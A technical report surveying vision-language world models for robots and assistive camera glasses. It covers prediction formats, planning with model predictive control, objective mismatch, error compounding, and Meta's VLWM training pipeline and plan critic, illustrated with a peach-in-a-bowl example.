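# Vision-language world models for embodied agents: what they can and cannot yet predict

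## What a world model is and what it can predict

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action an agent might take. The embodied agents in this report are robots and camera glasses that guide the wearer. A robot that learns only by trial and error will break some things, but with a world model it can compare the predicted results of several actions before carrying out any. Depending on the model, the prediction may be text, video or a numerical summary of the future.

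A small task can illustrate the parts of a world model. Someone tells a robot arm at a kitchen table to put a peach in a bowl. Both are on the table, but the bowl is half hidden behind a cereal box.

### States, actions and observations

Researchers usually describe such a situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework from control theory and reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from reward). *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) derives most of the field's vocabulary from this framework. The state, *s*, is a complete description of the table at one moment, including where every object is and how fast it is moving, how heavy and ripe the peach is, and what is already in the bowl. An action, *a*, is something the robot can do. The transition function, *T(s′|s,a)*, gives the probability that the table will be in state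 *s′* next if the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. Probabilities are needed because the same action can have different outcomes. A dropped peach might land in the bowl seven times in ten, bounce off the rim twice and roll onto the floor once.

The robot never has direct access to the state *s*, only to observations of it. *O(s)* is what its sensors return in state *s*, in this case a camera image. (Sensors are noisy, so strictly *O(s)* is a distribution over images, and *O(o|s)* is the probability of one particular image *o*.) The image shows the front of the bowl and the near side of the peach, but not a lemon at the bottom of the bowl or whether the peach is soft. The state is called "partially observable" because many different states would produce the same image.

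A model that receives only the latest image can therefore, at best, spread its prediction across the states that fit that image. Earlier images help, since the camera may have passed over the bowl a few seconds ago, when the lemon was in view. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes the common remedy, in which the model updates a memory at every step and uses random sampling to produce several possible futures instead of one.

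In principle there is an exact way to keep track of what the robot does not know. It holds a belief *b(s)*, a probability for each possible state, and after each action and observation it revises that belief:

*b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) · Σₛ T(s′|s,a) · b(s)*

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action, and the factor in front weights each state by how well it explains the new image. Suppose the robot thinks a peach is equally likely to be soft or firm, and squeezes it lightly. A light squeeze does not change the ripeness, so the sum leaves both probabilities at 0.5. If a soft peach shows a dent with probability 0.8 and a firm one with probability 0.1, then a dent in the next image raises the probability of "soft" to 0.4/0.45, or about 0.89. The squeeze does not move the peach closer to the bowl, but it helps the robot choose its grip, because a soft peach needs a gentler one.

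Large neural networks usually skip this sum and learn from recordings to predict the next image directly from the history of images and actions, *h*, and the next action, *a*, as *p(o′|h,a)*. Whatever they infer about the hidden part of the state stays inside the network. Robot logs include the motor commands, so a model can learn what follows from each. Ordinary video has no such labels, so a model trained on it alone learns what tends to come next. In kitchen videos people lift peaches gently, so the most likely continuation is an undamaged peach, which doesn't show what a hard squeeze would do. A model is action-conditioned if it takes an action as an input and predicts what follows from that action.

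To predict more than one step ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting point and predicts again. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. Oh reserves the word "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment. An error early in a rollout becomes part of the input to every later prediction.

### Text, pixels and learned features

Suppose now that the gripper holds the peach ten centimetres above the bowl, and the action under consideration is to open it.

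A model that predicts in text might output, "The peach is in the bowl. The gripper is open and empty." *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) introduces one such model, the Vision Language World Model, which writes out goals, actions and the changes the actions cause. A prediction like this is short and anyone can check it, but it doesn't specify most of the geometry. The example above would be true whether the peach had settled in the middle of the bowl or was balanced on top of the lemon.

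A model that predicts in pixels generates the video. Two seconds at ten frames a second, at a modest 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, require about 3.9 million numbers. The video shows where the peach falls and how it comes to rest, but the model must also generate the grain of the table and the print on the cereal box, which don't matter for the task. Once the peach drops behind the rim, the model must fill in a part of the bowl that no camera image has shown.

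Feature prediction, also called latent prediction, predicts a list of numbers representing a future frame instead of the frame's pixels. An encoder *E*, which is a neural network, turns an image *o* into such a list, *z = E(o)*. A second network *P* takes *z* and an action *a* and predicts the list for a later frame, *ẑ′ = P(z,a)*. Training compares *ẑ′* with *E(o′)*, the list computed from the actual later frame. People can't read *ẑ′* directly, but a program can measure how far it is from the list for a goal image, such as a photograph of the peach in the bowl. A planner can use the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, this way. The encoder is the weak point, because if it leaves a bruise on the peach out of *z*, the distance between lists can't reflect the bruise.

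In *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta favor predicting features. They argue that predicting pixels takes a lot of computation because it has to capture every detail, and that language models' text plans are prone to hallucination. They grant that features are only as useful as the causal structure they preserve. Meta builds feature-predicting models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the list of what can go wrong is fair.

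The division into three is a simplification. Some models for robotic manipulation predict point clouds, the motion of each visible point, or physical quantities such as contact. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field into five families, none specific to text. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) uses a different three-way division: verbal descriptions, generated images, and an "implicit" kind in which the model reasons without describing or drawing the intermediate scene. The implicit kind differs from feature prediction, which produces an explicit forecast that a program can compare with a goal.

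### Phrases and motor commands

The action can also take different forms, such as a phrase ("put the peach in the bowl") or a motor command ("move the gripper two centimetres down and open it"). Fung and colleagues treat the form of the action and what the model predicts as the two choices that shape every world model. Joint torques change every few milliseconds, while an action like "insert the battery" takes seconds or minutes. The action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2 uses commands that fall between these timescales. Each command is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation, which a faster conventional controller then turns into torques.

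Describing an action with a phrase differs from specifying the movement in more than time scale. A phrase covers many possible movements, some of which end with the peach on the floor, so a prediction from a phrase is at best an average over the ways of carrying it out. A phrase also often includes its own outcome. Given "put the peach in the bowl", a model can predict that the peach will be in the bowl without using the image. Given "two centimetres down, then open", it can't take the outcome from the wording, because whether the peach lands in the bowl depends on where the bowl is.

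A model can also predict either steps or visual outcomes. Step prediction forecasts, in words, the next actions in a task and the changes they cause, such as reaching for the peach, lifting it, carrying it over the bowl and letting go. Visual outcome prediction forecasts what the scene will look like, or where its objects will be, after a given action. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. It may list the four steps correctly but generate a video in which the peach passes through the side of the bowl, or it may predict the peach's fall accurately but fail to predict that letting go was the step to take. The distinction is not exactly the same as the one between text and video, since a sentence can describe a visual outcome ("the peach rests against the left side") and a generated video can show a sequence of steps.

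### Choosing an action by prediction

A planner uses a world model in a loop.

1. It proposes several candidate actions or sequences of actions.
2. The world model predicts the future that would follow from each.
3. A critic scores how close each predicted future comes to the goal.
4. The robot executes the beginning of the best sequence.
5. The camera returns a new image, and the loop starts again from there.

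The planner looks for the actions *a₀, …, a_{H−1}* that minimise a cost function *C(ŝ_H, g)*, where *ŝ_H* is the predicted state after *H* steps and *g* is the goal. Control engineers have long used this method, which they call model predictive control. As Zhu describes it, the controller executes only the first planned action, then solves the problem again with updated information.

For the peach, the candidate actions might be to open the gripper at once, to lower it and then open it, or to move it left and then open it. The model predicts that the peach will bounce out of the bowl after the first, stay in the bowl after the second, and end up on the table after the third. The second outcome is closest to the goal, so the arm starts to descend. When the arm is halfway down, a new image shows that the peach has slipped a little in the grip. The model then makes new predictions from the peach's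 current position, and the arm follows a new plan based on them.

When actions are described in phrases, a language model can propose them. For motor commands, planners commonly sample many sequences at random, keep those that score best, and sample again near them. If the world model is differentiable, the planner can instead use the gradient of the score to improve the actions. When the world model predicts features, the critic can simply measure their distance from the features of the goal. When it predicts text or video, the critic is usually another learned model, which can also make mistakes.

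A robot that drops the peach may have had a bad world model, or it may have had a good one but no good candidate to choose from, a misleading critic, or a gripper that did not do what the command specified. A planner needs predictions that rank the candidates correctly, even if they are inaccurate in other ways. If a model places every falling peach three centimetres too far to the left but lets the planner tell the good release from the bad ones, the robot will still succeed. But a model whose video is nearly perfect except when the peach touches the rim may rank the candidates wrongly. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that, in manipulation generally, a visually plausible future can get contact wrong, and a compact model that nobody can inspect may still control a robot well.

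A direct policy maps observations and an instruction straight to an action, *π(a|h,g)*, without the planning loop. The common kind in robotics is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers typically train one by behaviour cloning, adjusting the network until it gives high probability to the actions that human demonstrators took. At run time it doesn't generate candidates or score them with a critic, so it needs less computation than planning. However, it depends on the demonstrations. Zhu points out that small errors carry a cloned policy into situations its training data hardly covers, where it makes larger errors. Fung and colleagues expect planning to cope better with new situations, because the planner can evaluate an action that nobody demonstrated. That only holds if the world model's predictions stay sound in those situations.

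The two approaches are closer relatives than this makes them sound. The probability of an action and its result together factors into a policy and a world model:

*p(a,o′|h,g) = π(a|h,g) · p(o′|h,a,g)*

The joint distribution over the action and the next image can also be factored into a prediction of the next image and an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one observed state to the next. World-action models, robot policies trained to predict future video and actions together, use this relation. A world model can also provide simulated practice for training a policy without being used when the robot runs.

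### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores predictions or plans without letting the agent act on them and see the result. For example, a tester might give the model the first frames and the commands from a recording of an arm putting a peach in a bowl, then compare its prediction with the rest of the recording. The score measures whether the prediction matches what happened or, if it covers only realism, whether the prediction looks like something that could happen. Such tests are easy to run and repeat. But the recording contains only the action the arm took, and planning also requires predictions about other possible actions. A recording of a careful release can't be used to check a predicted drop from half a metre. Scoring plans against a recording has a similar problem. If the person in the recording washed the peach first, a plan that puts it straight in the bowl may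 lose marks even though it would have worked.

In a closed-loop test, the agent acts, observes the result and acts again, and is scored on whether it completes the task, such as putting a peach in a bowl. The score shows whether the whole system works but is less informative about the world model. Frequent new observations can compensate for poor predictions, and a weak gripper can make the agent fail even when the predictions are good.

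Testing whether prediction helps an agent act requires a comparison. In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) define the advantage of prediction as the gain in closed-loop success over a matched direct policy on the same tasks. Without that baseline, even a high success rate does not measure the advantage. They also argue for reporting the gain separately for each kind of ability, since prediction should help more when objects are out of sight or the task is long. It might not help when the task involves a single peach in plain view.

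### Where the term comes from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (Schmidhuber, 1990) applied the idea to neural networks, training a "model network" to predict the future inputs of a second network, the controller, which learned from the model's predictions of future "pain". Schmidhuber warned that if both networks trained at once, the controller might keep repeating the same silly actions, so the model would never learn what the alternatives would do. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) used the term "world model" and planned through a chain of such models. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) brought the idea to a wide audience with an agent that trained entirely inside a "dream" generated by its own model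 and then used the learned policy in the actual environment. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, made a world model central to a general design for intelligent machines, with a cost module to score the predicted futures, and argued for predicting features rather than pixels.

Since then the term has come to cover several things. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists four: a latent model used for planning, an action-conditioned video generator, an explicit structured simulation, and a platform that produces interactive environments. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, a company in the field, sorts world models by output into renderers, which produce images for people to look at; simulators, which produce states; and planners, which produce actions. It counts VLAs as planners, and therefore as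 world models. Wang and colleagues exclude any policy that makes no explicit prediction, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise classes the VLA as primarily a policy. The narrower usage is more practical here because it leaves direct policies as something to compare world models with.

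## Theoretical arguments about words, pixels and learned features

### Many futures from one frame

Predicting video is ill-posed, meaning that the available information doesn't determine a single answer. A peach balanced on the rim of a bowl may roll in or out, and both futures fit the same camera image. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* gives this as one reason to predict text instead of video. Another is that predicting video wastes computation on irrelevant detail, which Fung and colleagues also object to. LeCun (2025) goes further in lecture slides, claiming that generative architectures do not work for images and video at all. He adds that the world is only partly predictable and that probability distributions over so many continuous variables are intractable.

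The simplest kind of video model, which outputs a single future and learns by minimising squared error, predicts badly when more than one future is possible. Suppose a peach is equally likely to roll either of two ways, and a pixel will have brightness 200 if it rolls one way and 40 if it rolls the other. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is 120, which is wrong either way. Across a whole frame, these guesses produce two faint peaches. *Stochastic Adversarial Video Prediction* (2018) attributed blurry predictions to this averaging and proposed a model that takes a random input along with the past frames. Each random draw gives a different, sharp future. Current video generators, which turn random noise into frames, can also produce many futures from one image.

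So ill-posedness is a problem for any model that makes a single best guess, whatever the format. A text model that writes one sentence must also choose "in" or "out", and a deterministic feature predictor may output an average that matches neither. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts features, usually has a deterministic predictor. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a variant that predicts a distribution over features, but so far this variant exists only in theory and toy experiments.

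Sampling takes computation. If the peach rolls out one time in ten, a planner needs 22 samples for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, and 22 videos take far more computation than 22 sentences. The complaint about wasted detail is therefore the more serious one. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) works out when the waste matters for learning features. Predicting features is better when the irrelevant parts of the data vary a lot, as shadows and reflections in a kitchen do, while reconstructing the input is better when they vary little and researchers don't know which distortions of the input leave its meaning intact.

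The main counterargument for predicting pixels is that learned features may lack a detail that a task needs. Nothing in the basic feature-prediction objective prevents this. As *Delta-JEPA* (2026) points out, an encoder trained only to make its own outputs predictable can produce the same output for every image, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Designers add terms to the training objective to prevent this collapse, but an encoder can still lower its error by dropping whatever is hard to predict. The usual example is a traffic light, whose changes are hard to foresee but which a driver can't ignore. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) argues that an encoder can retain the light's colour because it helps predict whether the traffic will stop. In the paper's controlled experiments, unpredictable features could become better represented when they helped predict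 others. A soft spot on a peach might not help predict anything else if nobody in the training videos squeezes a peach, so an encoder could still drop it.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal but treats reconstruction as a good way to find out what a compressed representation has lost. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) defend visible predictions more firmly in *PAN 2*, which presents a world model where a language model writes what will happen and a video generator shows it. They argue that people can check such predictions against what the camera later records, while a loss on features doesn't guarantee that the features keep every distinction an action depends on. They build video generators, so they have an interest in defending visible predictions, whereas Meta has the opposite interest. *A Generalization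 Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in the number of features, since too few can't represent the dynamics well and a larger number takes more data to learn. On that account, the right amount of detail depends on the task and the data, and theory alone doesn't determine which format is best.

### What a sentence leaves out

Text usually discards more detail than learned features do. For example, the sentence "The peach is in the bowl, resting on the lemon" omits how far the peach sticks up above the rim, which way the stem points, and how wide the gap is between the peach and the side of the bowl. A robot that has to take the peach out needs to know the width of that gap, because a finger must fit into it.

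*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, by Jialong Wu and colleagues, puts this formally. It treats every description of the hidden state *s* as an observation, *o = e_φ(s)*, where *φ* selects the viewpoint or the medium. A photograph from above and a sentence are then two observations of one state. A model that reasons step by step alternates between reasoning steps *r*, written in text, and predicted observations *o*, which may be text or images. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in its final answer:

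*error in the answer ≤ Σ (errors in reasoning steps) + Σ (errors in predicted observations)*

Each error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones. A model that predicts no observations avoids the second sum, but it must then track the state internally, which tends to make the reasoning steps harder to learn.

They also bound how much the observations can help. With the time indices left out, the reduction in uncertainty about the next reasoning step satisfies

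*gain ≤ min( I(o; s), I(r; s, r′) )*

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another, and *r′* stands for the earlier reasoning steps. The gain can't exceed what the observations reveal about the state, or what the next step needs to know.

Suppose the peach is equally likely to be in any of 16 spots in the bowl, so that its position carries four bits. "The peach is in the bowl" supplies none of these bits. "The peach is in the left quarter of the bowl" narrows the position to four spots, which supplies two bits, and an image from above supplies all four. If the robot only has to report that the job is done, the first sentence is enough. If it must choose a quarter of the bowl for a second peach, it needs two bits, and the second sentence is as good as the image. The robot needs the image when it reaches for the peach. Until then, the image's extra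 detail gives the model more to get wrong, which adds to the second sum in the error bound.

Wu and colleagues use this analysis to derive their "visual superiority hypothesis", that for tasks grounded in the physical world, generated images make more informative and knowledge-rich world models than text does. The hypothesis doesn't follow from the theorems. Text can describe geometry using numbers, and in their experiments images gave no notable advantage on mazes or on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where one or two pairs of coordinates describe the state. The information argument also has a gap. In a puzzle such as paper folding, the starting image and the written folds determine every later view, so a drawing of the half-folded sheet adds no information in the information-theoretic sense. Any benefit would come from sparing the network a difficult calculation, which mutual information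 doesn't measure.

Their other argument, about prior knowledge, seems stronger. Internet videos show millions of objects turning, falling and folding, but people rarely write down the coordinates of these movements. A model may therefore have learned what a rotated object looks like without learning to calculate its rotated coordinates. It should adapt faster to new tasks that resemble its training data, and that resemblance can differ between text and images.

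Images also leave out information. Chen and colleagues gave PAN 2 a picture of a ball in a tube with a blue cap and a red cap, along with text stating that the red cap was glued shut, which the picture could not show. A separate agent that was not told about the glue proposed actions and observed the simulated results. On its sixth attempt, it got the ball out by removing the blue cap. PAN 2's written state holds such hidden facts, the timing of events and the camera's movement, while the video part supplies geometry and the details of motion. Chen and colleagues conclude that models working only with features of the current observation would struggle with this task. That's fair, but the limitation comes from having no memory or outside information, and a video model that sees only the current frame shares it.

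### Accuracy where decisions depend on it

The usual training objective doesn't measure whether a model ranks candidate actions correctly, although planning depends on it. Engineers commonly fit a model by maximising the log-likelihood of recorded transitions, *Σ log p_θ(s′|s,a)*, and a planner then uses the model to maximise reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named the gap between these two goals and measured it on simulated control tasks. They trained 1,000 models for one task, cartpole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Models that gave higher likelihood to recordings of expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data covering the whole range of states.

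They then took a good model, which earned a reward of 176 where expert runs earned over 179, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. Because they searched for this mismatch deliberately, the result doesn't show how large the problem is in ordinary training, but it does show that a high likelihood can't rule it out. The likelihood is averaged over thousands of transitions, and a plan may depend on only a few of them.

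Planning can make this worse. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. If a model wrongly predicts that a peach thrown across the kitchen lands in the bowl, a planner that compares thousands of action sequences has a good chance of finding that throw. Eysenbach and colleagues propose training the model and the policy together on one objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. Chen and colleagues think joint training risks replacing faithful simulation with "wishful simulation".

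Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler fix, giving more weight in training to transitions close to the best path. It helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance, and a model trained too close to that path did badly once the cart strayed from it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, from a Bayesian standpoint, learning from one-step transitions is theoretically optimal. A perfect model would work for every planner. The mismatch arises because real models have limited capacity and data, so they cannot be accurate everywhere.

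Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define which errors are harmless. Many planning methods rely on a value function *v(s)*, a number for how good each state is, and improve it with the Bellman update:

*T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s,a) + γ·v(s′) ]*

The update sets the value of a state to the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor *γ* below 1. Policy *π* chooses the action, and the model gives the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

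Suppose that a released peach lands in the left half of the bowl with probability 0.5, in the right half with probability 0.2 and outside with probability 0.3. A bad model predicts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. If a state is worth 1 when the peach is in the bowl and 0 otherwise, and there is no immediate reward, the true probabilities and the bad model's give the same update, 0.7*γ*, so the model's errors don't matter for this purpose. If the right half must instead be kept free for a lemon, only the left half is worth 1. The true update is then 0.5*γ*, but the bad model gives 0.1*γ*.

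Grimm and colleagues prove that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the class of value-equivalent models shrinks until only the true model remains. How much a designer can simplify the model therefore depends on how much they know about the robot's job. A robot that only puts peaches in bowls can use a crude model, but a household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language needs one that is right about far more. Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum-likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when the limited class of models being considered contains one.

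Value equivalence doesn't justify feature prediction, because the two discard different details. Value equivalence allows a model to discard only what makes no difference to the values, whereas a JEPA discards whatever doesn't help its predictions. A JEPA could therefore discard a traffic light that doesn't help to predict the rest of the scene, even though the light matters to a driver.

### How errors compound

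If each predicted transition is correct with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent, the probability that ten in a row are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 0.90 per transition, it is about 0.35.

Coarse steps do better in this calculation. A text model might cover a 20-second task in four steps, and if each is right with probability 0.95, all four are right with probability about 0.81. A model that predicts five times a second needs a hundred predictions, and each would have to be right with probability 0.998 to do as well. But predicting the next fifth of a second is easier than predicting the next five seconds, so the comparison doesn't settle which model is better.

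Real errors aren't independent. A confusing scene can spoil several predictions at once, and an early mistake can put the model in a situation unlike its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Chen and colleagues tested how errors compound in 100 household plans of three to six steps (4.6 on average), checking every step in the generated video. PAN 2 completed 75.1% of the steps and 34.0% of the plans in full. Independent errors would give about 27%, so the failures seem to have been concentrated in some of the plans. In this test, PAN 2 generated each plan in a single pass, without feeding its own output back in as a rollout does. On the curve they fitted across six models, raising step completion from 75% to 90% would raise the share of complete plans from about a third to two thirds.

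Treating a prediction as simply right or wrong is also too crude, since a position can be off by a millimetre. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves the standard bound for this case. Let *ε* be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let *L* be the largest factor by which it stretches the difference between two starting points. The error after each step is at most *L* times the error before it, plus *ε*, so after *K* steps it is at most

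*ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))*

With a one-millimetre error at each of ten steps, the bound is 10 millimetres if *L* is 1, about 26 if *L* is 1.2, and about 4.5 if *L* is 0.8. In the last case it never exceeds 5, however long the rollout. Physical situations differ in the same way. A peach rolling down the inside of a bowl ends up near the bottom wherever it started, so early errors fade. If the peach is balanced on the rim, a one-millimetre difference determines whether it falls in or out.

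Fresh observations help because the robot no longer has to start each prediction from the last one. They don't make any single prediction more accurate, and ten separate predictions, each with a 0.95 chance of being right, are all right only 60% of the time. But the robot can see that a step has failed and try again. Suppose a wrong prediction makes the step fail, the failure does no lasting damage, and a second attempt also works with probability 0.95. Allowing one retry per step then raises the success rate of each step to 0.9975, and the chance that all ten succeed to about 0.975. The important assumption is that failure does no lasting damage. The robot can pick up a peach that rolls off the table, but it can't undo dropping an egg, so for actions like that it depends on the prediction it made beforehand.

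### Whether capable agents need a world model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to it without building representations. Direct policies take a similar approach. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable direct policy must already encode a model of its environment.

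The theorem assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible changes such as breaking an egg. The agent chooses each action deterministically from the history and the goal. Goals can require a state now, next or eventually, and can combine into sequences and alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The theorem applies to an agent that, for every goal up to depth *n*, succeeds with at least *(1−δ)* times the best achievable probability.

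Anyone who can query such an agent with different goals can then compute an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability *P*, with error

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )*

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, an agent that will drop a peach a hundred times can aim for at most *k* landings in the bowl or for more than *k*, and its first action commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so as *k* rises, its choice switches near the expected number of landings. A switch near 70 means that a drop lands in the bowl about 70% of the time. For *P* = 0.7 and *δ* = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101.

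The bound can be too loose to be useful for rare events. With *P* = 0.01 and the same *δ*, it is about 0.015 at depth 101, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about an accident that happens once in a hundred tries. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only goals it can achieve with its next action, even an optimal policy reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities. They show this by constructing a policy that is optimal whatever value a given probability takes.

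A robot with a camera violates the assumption of full observation and often the assumption of a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its bound is looser and it requires *δ* to be below one half. It still defines goals in terms of true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

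None of this shows that a robot needs an explicit predictor. The theorem concerns what someone could work out from the policy's choices, and Richens and colleagues say it doesn't establish that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem would apply to a vision-language-action model that met its conditions, even if the model never generated a prediction of the future. Richens and colleagues take the result as encouragement to build explicit models, on the grounds that the agent has to learn the dynamics anyway. One could equally conclude that a good enough direct policy makes a separate model redundant. The practical case for an explicit predictor is that it can learn from video that contains no robot commands, and that a planner can query it about an action directly. Recovering a single probability from a policy takes many queries about long and artificial goals.

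## Predicting the next steps in words: tests on recorded activities

An assistant that helps someone wearing camera glasses follow a recipe has to give the next step in words rather than motor commands, and it needs some idea of what that step will do to the food. Fung and colleagues call this role coaching, and they doubt that prompting an ordinary language model or VLM is enough for it. In September 2025, Meta described its attempt at something better, the Vision Language World Model (VLWM). It learns from how-to videos and first-person recordings to write out the next steps and what each one changes.

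### From video to training text

Videos rarely come with a written goal or a list of state changes, so Meta's researchers used other models to write them. They explain in *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* that no practical setup combines sharp images, long videos and a large model that can follow complicated instructions. They therefore used a small model to describe pieces of video and a much larger one to read the descriptions.

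1. A video encoder turns each moment of the video into a list of features. An algorithm then joins neighbouring segments, always choosing the join that adds least to the variation within segments, until one segment covers the whole video. The record of these joins forms a tree, with the full video at the root and short actions at the tips.
2. A captioning model with 3 billion parameters describes the segments that last at least five seconds. The result is a "tree of captions". For Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, the captions take up less than 900 megabytes, against 1.1 terabytes for the video files.
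3. Llama-4 Maverick, a language model with 400 billion parameters, reads the captions, along with a speech transcript if there is one. It drafts a goal, an interpretation of the goal, and a list of actions with the state change that follows each.
4. The same model criticises its draft and rewrites it, twice.

In one example of this criticism, Llama-4 Maverick proposed splitting "Prepare the ingredients for Zucchini Curry" into washing, peeling and chopping, and dropping a step that only displayed the finished curry. The interpretation describes the current state and the required final state. For a dish of tomato and eggs, VLWM's own interpretation specifies soft tomatoes, well coated with egg. In its state change for preheating the skillet, the pan goes from cold to hot and the oil will stop the eggs from sticking.

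The pipeline processed about 180,000 videos, or 19,200 hours, and produced roughly 1.15 million plans with 5.7 million steps in total. The researchers added another 1.1 million plans derived from a text-only collection of reasoning problems. About 96% of the video hours come from HowTo100M, a collection of instructional web videos. First-person recordings account for only 122 hours and less than half a percent of the plans from video, although an assistant in a pair of glasses would rely entirely on first-person video.

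Llama-4 Maverick isn't given the video, so it can't check the captions against it. One of the paper's sample captions, all from a bicycle repair, describes the footage as coming from a camera mounted on a fishing rod. Even much stronger models still struggle to describe actions in first-person video. On *EgoActionBench* (2026), which scores both the timing and the content of the descriptions, a human expert scored 83.0, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63.6 and the open 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL 33.2. Some of VLWM's training text is therefore probably wrong, though the rewriting may remove the stranger errors. The same pipeline with a 2026 captioner would presumably produce text with fewer errors.

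### Planning in one pass or by search

VLWM starts from PerceptionLM-8B, a VLM with 8 billion parameters. During training it receives 32 video frames and learns to produce the pipeline's text:

*[frames] → goal, interpretation, ⟨A₀, ΔS₀⟩, ⟨A₁, ΔS₁⟩, …, ⟨A_N, ΔS_N⟩*

Here *A* is an action and *ΔS* is the change it causes. VLWM has to predict events it can't see, because the frames show only the past, whereas Llama-4 Maverick had captions of what happened afterwards. The same network acts as a policy when it generates an action and as a world model when it generates the change.

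The simple way to plan with VLWM is in one pass. The user supplies a goal, and VLWM generates an interpretation of that goal, the first action, its effect, the next action and so on, until it generates an end marker. Each predicted effect becomes part of the text VLWM uses to choose the next action. In this mode, VLWM can't go back and replace a bad step.

In the search mode, VLWM writes several plans with their predicted effects, a separate critic scores each plan, and the planner keeps the one with the best score. Another language model can propose the actions instead, so that VLWM only predicts their effects.

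The critic is a language model with 1 billion parameters. It reads the goal, the interpretation and the plan, and outputs one number. It doesn't see the video. Nobody labelled plans as good or bad to train it. Instead, the researchers took the beginning of a plan, the base, and made altered versions whose order of merit they could assume:

*C(base + correct next step) < C(base) < C(base + step from an unrelated task)*

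*C(base) < C(base with its steps shuffled)*

For each pair, training reduces the loss

*max(0, 1 + C₊ − C₋)² + 0.01·(C₊² + C₋²)*

where *C₊* is the cost of the version that should be cheaper and *C₋* is the cost of the other. (The paper has a minus sign in front of the first term, presumably a slip, since it would reward wrong rankings.) The first term disappears only when the better version is cheaper by at least 1. The second keeps the costs from drifting far from zero.

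Suppose the goal is to serve a washed peach in a bowl, and the base is "pick up the peach, rinse the peach". The critic gives the base a cost of 0.9. Adding "put the peach in the bowl" lowers the cost to 0.2, adding "tighten the bicycle wheel" raises it to 1.4, and swapping the base's two steps raises it to 2.1. All three rankings are right, but the first two gaps are less than 1. The first term is (1 + 0.2 − 0.9)² = 0.09 for the correct next step, (1 + 0.9 − 1.4)² = 0.25 for the bicycle wheel, and 0 for the swapped steps. Training will push the costs of the first two pairs further apart.

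These examples teach the critic which steps belong to a task and in what order. They don't include steps that belong to the task and come at the right time but would fail, such as lowering the peach into a bowl that is too small. The critic also trained on other material, including pairs of better and worse chatbot answers, but that is unlikely to teach it much about which physical steps would fail.

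### What the critic gains from state descriptions

To test the critic alone, the researchers took plans that reach their goal, appended irrelevant steps, and computed the cost after every step. The critic was right if the cost was lowest where the original plan ended. It was right on 96.9% of the plans from the caption pipeline. The best general-purpose text-matching model they tried, with eight times as many parameters, scored 67.3%, and chance was 8.8%.

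The test suits the critic, because its training penalised this kind of irrelevant step. On a different collection of plans, which list actions without state descriptions, it scored 50.0%, hardly better than the text-matching model's 49.3%. It had a clear lead on the robot plans in that collection, with 72.9% against 65.6%. In WorldPrediction, a multiple-choice test, the critic chose the correct plan from four options in 45% of cases.

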